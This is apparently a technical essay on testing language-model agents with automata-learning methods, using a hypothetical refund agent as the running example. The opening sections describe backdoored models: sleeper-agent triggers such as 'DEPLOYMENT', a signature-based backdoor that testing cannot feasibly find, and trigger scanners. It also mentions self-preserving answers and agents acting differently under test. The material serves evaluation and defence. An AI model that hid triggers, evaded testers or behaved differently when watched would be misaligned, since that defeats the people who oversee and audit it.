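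In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained such models in the "Sleeper Agents" experiment. According to a summary in *SilentCall* (2026), cues such as the stated year set off harmful text, and this behaviour survived safety training. In a later reconstruction of the experiment, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars at the start of the prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) searched the reconstructed model for its trigger and found a cluster of similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor.

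A year is much easier to guess than a random string, but a tester still has to think of varying it. The agents in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) had similarly ordinary triggers, including the city of Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, a request in French and a formal writing style. When the trigger appeared, the agent carried out a task the attacker had planted. In the refund agent's alphabet, every request is r, whatever its language or style. If the assessor's translator always turns r into the same informal English sentence, no sequence of i's and r's will set off a backdoor that responds to French, so the W-method will miss it at any depth.

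The choice of output symbols also matters. In the attack that *SilentCall* studies, the user receives the same reply whether or not the trigger is present, and the harm comes from a hidden tool call. A learner that records only the agent's messages would find no disagreement.

### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

A better testing program could not solve the problem in general. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, such that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find it by testing. Their construction uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks whether part of each input is a valid signature. If it is, the classifier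 changes its answer, and otherwise it gives the same answer as the original. Without the key, even a tester who can query both versions can't feasibly find an input on which they differ.

The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. The result is compatible with the W-method's guarantee, because the W-method would find the difference, but only after an infeasible number of tests.

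The theorem concerns classifiers, but a dishonest supplier could use the same trick in an agent by adding a signature check to the harness. The refund agent would then pay any customer whose message ended in a valid signature, and no practical amount of testing would reveal this. Someone who read the harness's code would probably notice the check, since this construction does not hide it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove the stronger result that a backdoor can stay hidden from a tester who has the complete network and its training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. This result covers two simple types of network with one hidden layer and doesn't extend to language models. For one type, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. In 2026 the designers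 of HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, withdrew it from standardisation because of an attack completed with AI assistance. One designer, quoted by Universiteit Leiden (2026), said the attack exposed a weakness in HAWK's design but left the underlying mathematics intact.

The backdoors that researchers have planted in language models are less well hidden, at least from someone who has the weights. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for their triggers. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner can extract fragments of them. A trigger in the input also produces distinctive patterns in attention and output probabilities, which the scanner uses to pick out the trigger from the fragments.

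*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the zero-failures bound, 13 clean results still allow a false-alarm rate as high as about 21%. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the scanner doesn't examine an agent's harness or external memory. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* notes that the scanner focuses on fixed triggers and that triggers that depend on context may be harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028", and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

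So an assessor who suspects a planted backdoor should ask for the weights and the harness's code before running more tests. The same sources suggest that even with full access, the assessor can't be certain whether there is a backdoor.

### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

Most rare failures are probably not planted, and an assessor can test for these with better methods than counting clean runs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that a test which records only "failed" or "didn't fail" discards information. A request that the model refused this time may have had one chance in a thousand of succeeding, or one in a billion. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability. An assessor can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same request or, with less computation, from the probabilities that the model assigns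 to the words of one particular harmful answer.

These probabilities matter even when they are all small. If 100,000 requests each have one chance in 100,000 of producing a failure, the probability of at least one failure is 63%. But most of the risk often comes from a few requests with unusually high probabilities of failure. The method therefore forecasts how the highest probabilities will rise with the number of requests.

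Let Q(n) be the threshold such that only one request in n has an elicitation probability above it. Jones and colleagues find that −log Q(n) tends to follow a power law in n. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a reason to expect this. They transform each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to higher scores.

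Suppose an assessor tries 1,000 wordings of a refund request from an unidentified customer. One wording in 100 gets the agent to pay with a probability above 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 with a probability above 10⁻³. As n, the number of wordings, grows tenfold from 100 to 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the power law continues, the exponent will be 2.25 for 10,000 wordings and about 1.69 for 100,000. The assessor should therefore expect the worst of 100,000 wordings to succeed about 2% of the time, even though the agent may never have paid during the tests.

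Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast how often requests would exceed a danger threshold that none had crossed in testing, and were typically off by a factor of six or seven. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was typically off by a factor of thousands, because the curve that fit average requests well was a poor fit for extreme ones.

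In another experiment they varied a model's instructions and forecast how likely it was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The questions were synthetic, and a model's choice between two options may not match what it does when it acts freely. None of the experiments involved complete runs of an agent with tools, in which a "request" would be a whole scripted conversation and each sample would take far more computation.

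The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues is the best available reply to the objection that tests give no information about failures too rare to appear in them. Their forecasts reached up to three orders of magnitude beyond the number of requests tested. The method depends on two assumptions, which they discuss. Requests in use have to come from the same distribution as the test requests. This assumption fails if users adapt their wording to what works, or if the agent behaves differently when tested. The test set also has to be large enough to show the shape of the extreme tail.

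A planted trigger can violate the second assumption completely. The method uses the worst requests in a small sample to predict still worse ones. With a backdoor, the probability of failure may be close to one for requests that contain the trigger and close to zero for all others. The phrases that resembled the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger without setting it off suggest that this can happen. The ten highest scores would then come from the model's ordinary weaknesses, and the forecast would be accurate for those weaknesses but miss the backdoor.

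## When the same question gets different answers

A language model agent can refuse a request in one conversation and grant the same request in the next, but L* submits each query only once and keeps the first answer. Whether repeating a query helps depends on why the answers differ.

### Where the variation comes from

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts the causes of differing answers by the layer at which they enter the agent. The most familiar cause is sampling, in which a pseudo-random number generator picks each token according to the model's probabilities. A different token early in a reply can turn a refusal into a clarifying question or a call to the refund tool. If the assessor fixes the generator's starting value and everything else stays the same, the run repeats exactly, but the assessor then sees only one of the many runs the agent could produce.

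An assessor can also set the temperature to zero, so that the agent always takes the most probable token. Answers can still vary, because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects the rounding. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. A forum summary of Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different completions. With arithmetic that didn't depend on the batch, all 1,000 were identical.

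*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured the effect on small open models. For one of them, increasing the batch size from 1 to 32 changed 320 of 32,640 next-token choices in a common 16-bit number format and none in a 32-bit format. When a small model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the solutions differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such numerical effects are negligible for tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. These effects therefore matter most when the agent is nearly undecided, and should hardly change how often it makes a rare payment. Setting the temperature to zero could remove that payment from the tests entirely, but the agent in use, which normally samples, would still make it.

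Tool results can also vary, for example when an order database changes or a lookup times out. Hydari and Iqbal recommend replaying recorded tool results, which makes answers easier to reproduce. However, the learned machine then describes the agent only under those results. If the agent pays whenever the identity check times out, but the check never times out in the replayed results, the machine won't include that payment.

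Finally, small changes of wording can have large effects. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Phi-4 called a tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of episodes, depending on which of three descriptions of the tool it received. *Read and Ignore* (2026) reworded the instructions of self-directed agents without changing their meaning. One model had probed boundaries in 2.7–3.7 turns per run, and after the rewording it did so in at most 0.1.

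Some measurements combine several of these causes. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that only 79% of single test runs gave the same verdict with all three random seeds. Agents may also reach the same verdict through different sequences of actions, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures the consistency of outcomes and of action sequences separately. If the alphabet includes tool calls, L* treats a harmless change in their order as a different answer.

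Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, asked 18 models simple questions in groups of four close variants, without tools. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, they succeeded on 85.8% of the groups on average. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 95.6% of questions correctly on a single try and 93.8% correctly on all four tries, but it got all 16 tries right for only 80.5% of groups. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing its variants. An assessor who tests one wording of a refund request many times may therefore learn little about the other wordings that share the symbol r.

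### What one odd answer does to L*

Apart from its rare improper payments, the random refund agent needs only two states: one for unidentified customers, whom it refuses, and one for identified customers, whom it pays. To see how an improper payment affects the table, suppose the agent happens to pay when the learner first sends rr and gives its usual answer to every other query.

After the prefix r, a request now seems to lead to payment, just as it does after i. L* therefore merges r with i and proposes a machine that pays anyone who asks twice. The test sequence rrr contradicts this, because the agent refuses all three requests. L* adds the prefixes of rrr to the upper part and finds an inconsistency: r and i have equal rows, but after one more request their rows differ. It adds the suffix rr to separate them:

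| Upper prefixes | Suffix i | Suffix r | Suffix rr |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | ok | refuse | pay |
| r | ok | pay | refuse |
| rr, rrr | ok | refuse | refuse |
| i | ok | pay | pay |

The one odd answer appears in two cells of the table, because the input rr can be split into r followed by r or the empty prefix followed by rr. The table then has four distinct rows, so L* builds four states, two of which are spurious. The resulting machine refuses an unidentified customer's first request, pays the second and refuses all later ones, a rule the agent does not have.

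If a table contains 100 answers to requests from unidentified customers, there is an 87% chance that at least one is a payment. Each invented state also requires new rows, which may contain more odd answers. L* is guaranteed to stop only if the answers are correct, so with random answers it may keep adding states indefinitely.

### Experiments with noisy answers

Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, tested a later variant of L* on fifty random DFAs. They flipped the answer for each input sequence with a small probability, and a flipped answer stayed flipped. Random tests replaced the equivalence queries. They then measured how often the learned machine disagreed with the original DFA:

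| Answers flipped | Sequences the learned machine got wrong |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.25% | 0.33% |
| 0.15% | 0.027% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% |

Learning amplified noise above a threshold of about 0.25% and removed most of the noise below it. The learner rarely found a machine that passed its equivalence tests. Most runs reached the limit of 250 rounds, and the resulting machines had on average about twice as many states as the originals. The random refund agent gives its unusual answer to 2% of unidentified requests, eight times the threshold.

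Ye and colleagues also tried deviations that followed a rule based on a running count of the input symbols. The learned machine was usually closer to the deviating system than to the original DFA, however small the deviation. They count this as a lack of robustness, but an assessor would welcome it, because the assessor wants to find an agent's systematic departures from its intended rules.

The usual remedy for noise is to repeat each query and take the majority answer. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) compares this remedy with a method that can revise earlier answers. The program stores all observations in a tree outside the learner. When a new answer contradicts an old one, the program revises the tree and restarts the learner, which reads the remaining answers from the tree without querying the system again. At the end, the program returns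 the hypothesis that appeared most often during the run.

The experiments used 36 machines from earlier applications of automata learning, with between 4 and 66 states and artificial noise added. Overall, the revising method found the correct machine in 95.5% of runs, compared with 79.5% for standard learners with repetition and voting. Much of the gain came from needing fewer repeats. The correct machine was defined as the one without the noise, so if the noise is an occasional improper payment, a method that succeeds by this measure leaves that hazard out of the learned machine.

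### Errors that repetition cannot remove

Majority voting works well when each answer is wrong independently with a probability p below one half. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026), which concerns group decisions but uses the same kind of query, gives the calculation. By Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, the majority of r answers is wrong with probability at most exp(−r(1 − 2p)²/2). For all Q queries to have correct majorities with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to repeat each one

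r = 2 ln(Q/δ) / (1 − 2p)²

times, rounded up. With 4,500 queries, p = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, that is 29 repeats.

The paper adds that persistent errors require a different model. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, call an error persistent if the wrong answer is more probable than the right one. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether various binary numbers were divisible by three, 30 times each, and for several numbers it was wrong more often than right. Repeating the question makes such an error look more certain. If a model answers correctly 30% of the time, the majority of 101 answers is wrong with probability above 99.99%.

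Kelly and colleagues gave each model six tries at each question. Averaged over the models, about half of the questions that a model didn't always get right were ones it got wrong every time, and the other half were ones it sometimes got right.

Changing a prompt's wording can also change the answer in ways that repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models the same table of genetic data and two similar prompts asking for a ranked list of 20 genes. For some models the two lists hardly overlapped, even when each prompt produced nearly the same list every time. Likewise, repeating one refund sentence a thousand times gives a precise measure of the response to that sentence only.

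Batch effects can be just as persistent. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changed tokens when they ran the same sequence alone twice. An assessor using a quiet test server at temperature zero could therefore get the same answer every time, while customers on the busy production server get a different one. Varying the wording and the server load between repeats lets the assessor see both effects as variation in the answers.

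### CAPAL: deciding whether two histories share a state

Chen and colleagues designed an algorithm, CAPAL, to handle persistent errors. In their setting, the teacher is a language model that receives a written description of a set of sequences, such as "words with an even number of a's", and answers whether particular sequences belong to the set. The model makes persistent errors, but the algorithm can use a perfect equivalence query to correct them.

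L* treats two prefixes as different states if a single suffix separates them. CAPAL instead applies a same-state test that compares their answers over many suffixes:

1. CAPAL estimates the teacher's error rate η from a small number of queries. It deliberately errs on the high side, because it stores verdicts of "different" and reuses them.
2. It calculates a noise floor, the rate at which two prefixes of the same state would disagree because of errors alone. They disagree when exactly one of the two answers is wrong, which has probability 2η(1 − η). With η = 0.05, the noise floor is 9.5%.
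3. It picks m suffixes and calculates the share on which the two prefixes disagree.
4. It adds a tolerance for chance, √(ln(2/α) / 2m), up to a fixed maximum. This comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and α is the accepted probability of wrongly separating two prefixes of the same state. With m = 100 and α = 0.05, the tolerance is 13.6%.
5. It declares the prefixes different only if their disagreement exceeds the noise floor plus the tolerance. In this example, they would have to disagree on at least 24 of the 100 suffixes.

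CAPAL then builds a hypothesis as L* does. It uses a tree to store the suffixes that separate states, so it can repair an inconsistency by adding a single suffix. Each counterexample comes with a trustworthy answer, which replaces the teacher's answer for that sequence. If the counterexample also exposes a wrong transition, CAPAL adds a suffix. In one run, the target language was all words with an even number of a's, and the teacher wrongly accepted "a". The first hypothesis had the right transitions but accepted every word. The counterexample "a" corrected that answer, and the second hypothesis was right.

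Chen and colleagues tested CAPAL on a collection of 200 DFAs with 2 to 50 states, using GPT-4o as the teacher. The last two columns give the share of DFAs that each algorithm learned exactly:

| How the teacher answered | Wrong answers | L* | CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 15.6% | 7.1% | 25.0% |
| After written reasoning | 6.8% | 39.3% | 57.1% |
| With reasoning and selected examples | 4.7% | 53.6% | 82.1% |
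| Through a program it had written | 1.3% | 67.8% | 92.8% |

CAPAL beat L* with every kind of teacher, by about 18 to 29 percentage points, but better answers helped more. Switching from direct answers to a program raised L*'s share by about 61 points and CAPAL's by about 68. An older method that repairs errors using only counterexamples did slightly better than CAPAL (71.4% against 67.9%) when a second pass checked the teacher's reasoning.

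Much of this changes when the language model is the object of study, because the state machine should then match the agent's own behaviour, whereas a teacher's answers are judged against the written description. If the refund agent always pays customers who write in French, the learner should keep that behaviour, even though it is a persistent error by the company's rules. The learner should remove only measurement errors, such as when a translator records "I can't refuse you" as a refusal. Having the model write a program to answer the queries is also unsuitable here, because the assessor would then be studying the program instead of the agent.

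A perfect equivalence query is also unavailable. Chen and colleagues simulated a query that missed up to 10% of wrong hypotheses, and found that repeating it up to four times brought accuracy back close to 100%. However, they made the failures independent, whereas a set of tests that contains no French will miss the French payments all four times.

The idea of comparing histories statistically over many continuations does carry over, but the thresholds can hide a hazard. In the deterministic refund agent, the states "Start" and "Refused once" differ after only one continuation, rr. Among 100 suffixes, the true difference is therefore at most 1%, so CAPAL's test with the thresholds above would almost certainly merge the two states. Chen and colleagues' guarantee assumes that different states disagree at a rate clearly above the noise floor.

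### What a majority vote deletes

Suppose an assessor uses L* to learn the random refund agent, repeating every query 101 times and recording the majority answer. When the query is one request from an unidentified customer, the expected result is about 99 refusals and two payments, so the assessor records "refuse". The probability that payments win the vote is below 10⁻⁵⁷. L* then runs without contradictions and returns a two-state machine that always refuses unidentified customers. A model checker would confirm that this machine never pays without identification.

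With 101 repeats, the probability of at least one improper payment is 87%, so the assessor has probably seen the hazard, but taking the majority answer discards it. Majority voting can also hide much more frequent hazards. If the agent paid 40% of unidentified requests, the majority of 101 answers would still be "refuse" about 98% of the time.

Recording the frequency of each answer would keep this information, but it requires far more repeats. To estimate a rate p to within ε at 99% confidence, the normal approximation requires about 2.576² · p(1 − p)/ε² repeats. With p = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, that is about 1,300 repeats for each table entry. Hoeffding's bound requires ln(2/0.01)/(2ε²), or about 26,500. The normal approximation requires fewer because it assumes a rate near 2%, whereas Hoeffding's bound holds for any rate.

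The ten queries that filled the first refund table would therefore require 13,000 conversations by the normal approximation, or 265,000 by Hoeffding's bound. A learner that needs 4,500 queries would require 5.9 million or 119 million conversations. If fifty copies of the agent together finished one conversation per second, these larger totals would take 68 days or almost four years.

Finding out that a payment is possible takes far fewer repeats. If a payment occurs 2% of the time, the assessor has a 99% chance of seeing at least one in 228 repeats.

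### Keeping every observed output

Some learners store the set of all outputs they have seen for each query and build a nondeterministic machine, in which one state and one input can have several transitions. *Mining Precise Test Oracle Modelled by FSM* (2022) defines each transition by a state, an input, an output and a next state. Such a machine is observable if the state, input and output together determine the next state, so an observer can follow the machine's state from its inputs and outputs.

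If the assessor ends each conversation at the first improper payment, the random refund agent becomes:

| State | On input i | On input r |
|---|---|---|
| Unidentified | ok, go to Identified | refuse, stay; or pay, go to Paid without identification |
| Identified | ok, stay | pay, stay |

The hazard now appears as a transition, and a model checker will find that an unidentified customer can reach it with a single request. The two answers that conflicted in L*'s table no longer do, since both belong to the same set. Michele Volpato and Jan Tretmans adapted active learning to nondeterministic systems of this kind in 2015.

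Rare outputs still cause errors, because the learner compares sets of observed outputs and a set may be incomplete. If two histories both lead to Unidentified and the next request is repeated 101 times after each, there is a 23% probability that the agent pays at least once after one history and never after the other. The table would then have {refuse, pay} in one row and {refuse} in the other, and the learner would add a false state to account for the difference. With 228 repeats the probability falls to about 2%, but a table contains many such pairs. Rarer outputs need far more repeats: a payment made once in 10,000 requests would need about 46,000 to appear with 99% probability.

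The machine also doesn't record how often each transition occurs, so an assessor who needs to know the size of the risk has to use a model that keeps the probabilities.

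## Learning probabilistic automata by queries

A learner can read those probabilities directly if it has access to the language model's next-token probabilities. Otherwise it has to estimate them by running the agent many times and counting the outputs. Reading them takes one query instead of hundreds or thousands, but it is often impossible with an agent.

### Reading probabilities from a network

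Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had extracted automata from the email network, later adapted L* to work with probabilities. In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (2019), they extracted PDFAs from recurrent networks that predict the next symbol. These networks predate today's large language models, but researchers developed later methods in response to this one.

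A membership query returns the probability of the last symbol of a sequence, given the symbols before it. The probability of the whole sequence would be less useful, because it shrinks with every symbol. Long sequences would all have probabilities close to zero, so the learner would mistake them for one another.

The table starts with one column for each symbol and one for the end of the sequence, so each row contains the full distribution over what comes next. As in L*, the learner adds rows until the table is closed and columns until it is consistent. A recurrent network can reach an unlimited number of internal states with slightly different probabilities, so if the learner compared rows exactly, it could keep adding states forever. The learner therefore treats two rows as equal if no entry differs by more than a tolerance t, usually 0.1.

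To turn rows into states, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. It clusters similar rows.
2. It splits any cluster whose members lead to different clusters on the same symbol, because a PDFA allows only one destination for each state and symbol.
3. It splits the clusters further until all rows within a cluster agree pairwise to within t.
4. It repeats step 2, since step 3 may have created new conflicts.

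Each state's probabilities are averages over its rows, with more weight on more likely histories. For the equivalence query, the learner draws up to 500 sequences from the network and up to 500 from the PDFA. It compares the two distributions after every prefix of these sequences, and any difference above t yields a counterexample. The learner can stop early if time runs out. The PDFA is then within t of the network after every history in the table, but not necessarily after other histories.

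Weiss and colleagues trained 20 networks with two layers of 20 to 100 units each. Ten learned data sets from SPiCe, a next-symbol prediction competition, and ten learned small artificial languages. They compared the PDFA with the network on two measures. The word error rate is the share of positions at which the two disagree about the most probable next symbol. The ranking score (normalised discounted cumulative gain) adds up the network's probabilities for the PDFA's top few symbols, with less weight on lower ranks, and divides the sum by the highest possible one, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

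The table compares the PDFAs with n-grams, which predict the next symbol from the last few symbols alone:

| Network trained on | PDFA: word errors | PDFA: ranking score | N-gram: word errors | N-gram: ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cycle of nine states | 0% | 1.000 | 12.9% | 0.966 |
| SPiCe 2 (synthetic) | 8.0% | 0.972 | 27.8% | 0.894 |
| SPiCe 4 | 30.1% | 0.829 | 9.9% | 0.968 |
| SPiCe 6 | 59.3% | 0.644 | 28.5% | 0.888 |

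When the training data came from a small automaton, the method recovered its structure exactly, within about a minute. On most of the data sets from natural language, software and biology, the much simpler n-gram models performed better. On seven of the ten SPiCe networks, the learner stopped near its limit of 5,000 prefixes with almost 5,000 states, so it had merged hardly any histories and the resulting automata were too large to inspect by eye.

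Neither measure would help an assessor looking for a rare hazard. If a learned machine pays unidentified customers 40% of the time instead of 2%, it still ranks "refuse" first and "pay" second, so it has no word errors at this point and a perfect ranking score.

### Why a tolerance causes trouble

The tolerance can determine whether the learned machine has any structure. On SPiCe 1, with t = 0.1, the learner accepted a machine with a single state and a word error rate of 37.6%. With t = 0.05 and no cut-off for improbable sequences, it built a machine with 152 states, and the word error rate fell to 9.3%. Weiss and colleagues suggest starting with a large tolerance and reducing it if the learner finishes too quickly.

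A second problem is that closeness is not transitive, and a smaller tolerance does not solve this. For example, a refund agent might become more likely to pay an unidentified customer with each request, and every customer it refuses asks again.

| Request | Refuse | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Third and later | 0.74 | 0.26 |

With a tolerance of 0.10, the first request counts as equal to the second, and the second as equal to the third. But the first and third differ by 0.16, so the three cannot all share a state. The learner has to group the second request with either the first or the third.

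Grouping the second request with the first causes a conflict, because a refusal on the first leads to the second, which is in the same group, while a refusal on the second leads to the third, which is not. The learner has to split the group again and ends up with three states. Grouping the second request with the third causes no conflict, because a refusal on either leads to the third request or a later one, so two states are enough.

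Both machines are within the tolerance, and the order in which the learner merges rows determines which one it builds. An assessor who learns one machine before a software update and another after it might therefore see a change even though the agent behaves exactly as before. Carrasco and colleagues give a similar example, in which three permitted groupings of the same distributions produce machines with three, three and two states.

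### Congruences

Carrasco and colleagues avoid the problem by first sorting distributions into non-overlapping classes, such as those formed by the ten equal intervals described earlier. Two histories u and v belong to the same state if, for every continuation w, the distributions after uw and vw are in the same class. This relation is a congruence, so it is transitive, and if it holds for two histories, it still holds when the same symbol is added to both.

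In the example above, the payment probabilities 0.10 and 0.18 fall into the same interval, and 0.26 falls into the next one. But after one more refusal, the first request leads to 0.18 and the second to 0.26, which are in different intervals. The congruence therefore separates all three requests, and the machine has three states regardless of the order of merging.

Carrasco and colleagues call a language model regular, relative to the chosen classes of distributions, if the congruence divides all histories into finitely many equivalence classes. They prove that a language model is regular exactly when some PDFA gives, after every history, a distribution in the same class as the language model's. For a regular language model, their version of L* always stops and finds the smallest such PDFA, provided that it has a perfect equivalence query.

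This equivalence does not hold for tolerances. Their counterexample is a language model with a single symbol, a. After each a, the model either continues or stops. It continues with probability 0.4 after certain numbers of a's, such as 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11, and with probability 0.6 otherwise. The gaps between these numbers keep growing. With a tolerance of 0.15, a one-state machine that always continues with probability 0.5 is within the tolerance everywhere.

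But a learner that builds states by grouping histories can't find this machine. The gap to the next special number is different after each special number, so for any two of these histories, some continuation leads to 0.4 after one and 0.6 after the other. These values differ by more than 0.15, so no two of the histories can share a state. The learner therefore needs infinitely many states, even though one state is an adequate description.

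Fixed intervals can separate probabilities that are closer together than some they group. For example, 0.199 and 0.201 fall into different intervals, while 0.101 and 0.199 share one. Weiss and colleagues rejected intervals because they may separate distributions too aggressively at the edges. The problem is worse when the learner has only estimates, since a small sampling error can move a probability across a boundary and create a false state. Congruences therefore work better for a learner that can read probabilities directly than for one that must estimate them by counting outputs.

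### Exact weights

In Pasti and colleagues' weighted L*, a membership query returns the weight of a whole sequence, such as its probability. Two prefixes share a state if their rows are proportional, and the comparison uses no tolerances or intervals. In the random refund agent, each refusal after which an unidentified customer asks again has probability 0.70, so adding one such refusal to a history multiplies every entry in its row by 0.70. The longer and shorter histories have different probabilities, but they belong to the same state because the probabilities of what follows are the same.

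The algorithm returns the smallest deterministic machine that gives every sequence its exact weight. Its running time grows no faster than the fifth power of the number of states. It requires exact weights, a perfect equivalence query and a target that some deterministic weighted automaton can generate. Unlike ordinary finite automata, some weighted automata have no deterministic equivalent.

Pasti and colleagues suggest using the language model itself to answer the queries, but acknowledge that not every language model has an efficient finite-state description and that in practice a researcher may have to learn a simplified version. Rounding would also be a problem, because an exact comparison treats two rows that should be proportional as different states if they differ in the last decimal place. The batch effects described earlier are enough to produce such differences.

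### Learning from samples alone

When the learner can't read probabilities, it has to estimate them. In *L\*-based learning of Markov decision processes (extended version)*, Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2021) developed a version of L\* that needs only to reset a system, send inputs and record outputs. They assume the system is a Markov decision process in which the input and the observed output together determine the next state. They first prove that an ideal version with exact output distributions finds the smallest correct model. The practical version replaces each distribution with counts, such as 98 refusals and 2 payments.

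In each round, the learner first makes the table closed and consistent, using a statistical test to decide whether two rows differ. It then builds a hypothesis, sending any transition with too few observations to a state called "chaos". Next, it looks for counterexamples by running new tests and by comparing the hypothesis with all the runs collected so far. Finally, it collects more runs for sequences it has rarely seen.

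That last step is harder than in ordinary L* because the learner chooses the inputs but not the outputs. Muškardin and colleagues calculate that if a system has two equally likely outputs at each step, observing one particular history of eight steps takes 256 attempts on average. To avoid waiting for one particular history, their improved algorithm arranges the sequences of interest in a tree and moves down from the root, following whichever output the system gives. It favours inputs that lead to histories whose state is still uncertain.

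Random outputs also affect which learning methods are efficient. The Rivest–Schapire method saves queries in deterministic learning, but with random outputs it has to sample particular long histories repeatedly. On a simulated slot machine, it needed about 1,084,000 runs, compared with 564,000 for Angluin's simpler treatment of counterexamples.

The algorithm has no natural stopping point, since more samples always improve the estimates. Tappler and colleagues stop when the hypothesis can no longer reach the chaos state and 99% of the histories in the table match exactly one state. They also set a minimum and a maximum number of rounds. Muškardin and colleagues stop when the share of histories that match exactly one state levels off, because they observed that the learned model's errors levelled off at about the same time. Both teams' algorithms converge to the correct model as the number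 of runs goes to infinity, but neither stopping rule guarantees the accuracy of the returned model.

### The test that separates two states

Both algorithms can use a test based on Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose an output occurred f₁ times in n₁ trials after one history and f₂ times in n₂ trials after another. The histories count as different if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| > (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂) · √(½ ln(2/α)),

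where α controls the risk of a false alarm. As with a fixed tolerance, passing this test is not transitive. The learner therefore picks the history with the most data as the representative of a state, adds every history that the test can't distinguish from it, and repeats this with the histories that are left. Unlike with a fixed tolerance, the ambiguity disappears as data accumulates. With α = 0.05, about 1,150 trials after each history are enough to separate payment probabilities of 0.10 and 0.18.

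The test needs many more trials when the outputs are rare. It needs about 18,400 trials after each of two histories to tell them apart if the agent pays 2% of the time after one and never pays after the other.

Suppose an agent always refuses an unidentified customer's first request but pays 2% of second requests. The learner has recorded 10,000 first requests with no payments and 2,000 second requests with 40 payments. The observed difference of 0.02 is below the threshold of 0.044, so the learner merges the two histories. In the algorithm of Muškardin and colleagues, the merged state takes its probabilities from the representative, here the first request. The resulting machine never pays an unidentified customer, although the learner's data include 40 such payments. A later test may return such a payment as a counterexample, but the learner keeps the histories merged until it has enough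 data to separate them, and it can stop before then.

The 2021 algorithm would separate these histories immediately. Once it has enough observations of two histories, it also treats them as different if some output has occurred after one but never after the other. This rule preserves rare hazards in the learned model, but it creates false states when an output is missing by chance, as the nondeterministic learner described earlier does.

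Muškardin and colleagues also offer the chi-squared test, which compares all output counts together. In one example, their faulty coffee machine failed 7 times in 154 trials after one history and 16 times in 81 after another. The chi-squared test detects a difference between the two histories, but the Hoeffding test does not. To distinguish a payment rate of 2% from zero, the chi-squared test needs about 280 trials after each history, even with the correction they apply for small counts.

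In their experiments on two protocols, the Hoeffding test performed slightly better, with generally lower errors and more consistent learning effort. They also warn that the chi-squared approximation can be poor when outputs are rare. An assessor looking for improper payments should still prefer the chi-squared test to the Hoeffding test, or keep the 2021 rule, because a false merger can hide the hazard, which is worse than losing time to a false state.

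### Samples and errors on the benchmarks

Tappler and colleagues tested their algorithm on gridworlds, in which a robot moves between tiles, sometimes slips and can observe little more than the terrain under it. The smaller gridworld has 35 states, and the algorithm found exactly 35 in each of ten repetitions, after about 355,000 runs on average. If the robot chooses the best moves, it reaches its goal within 11 steps with probability 0.962. The learned models gave 0.960 on average, while models from IoAlergia, a passive learner that received about the same amount of data, gave 0.211.

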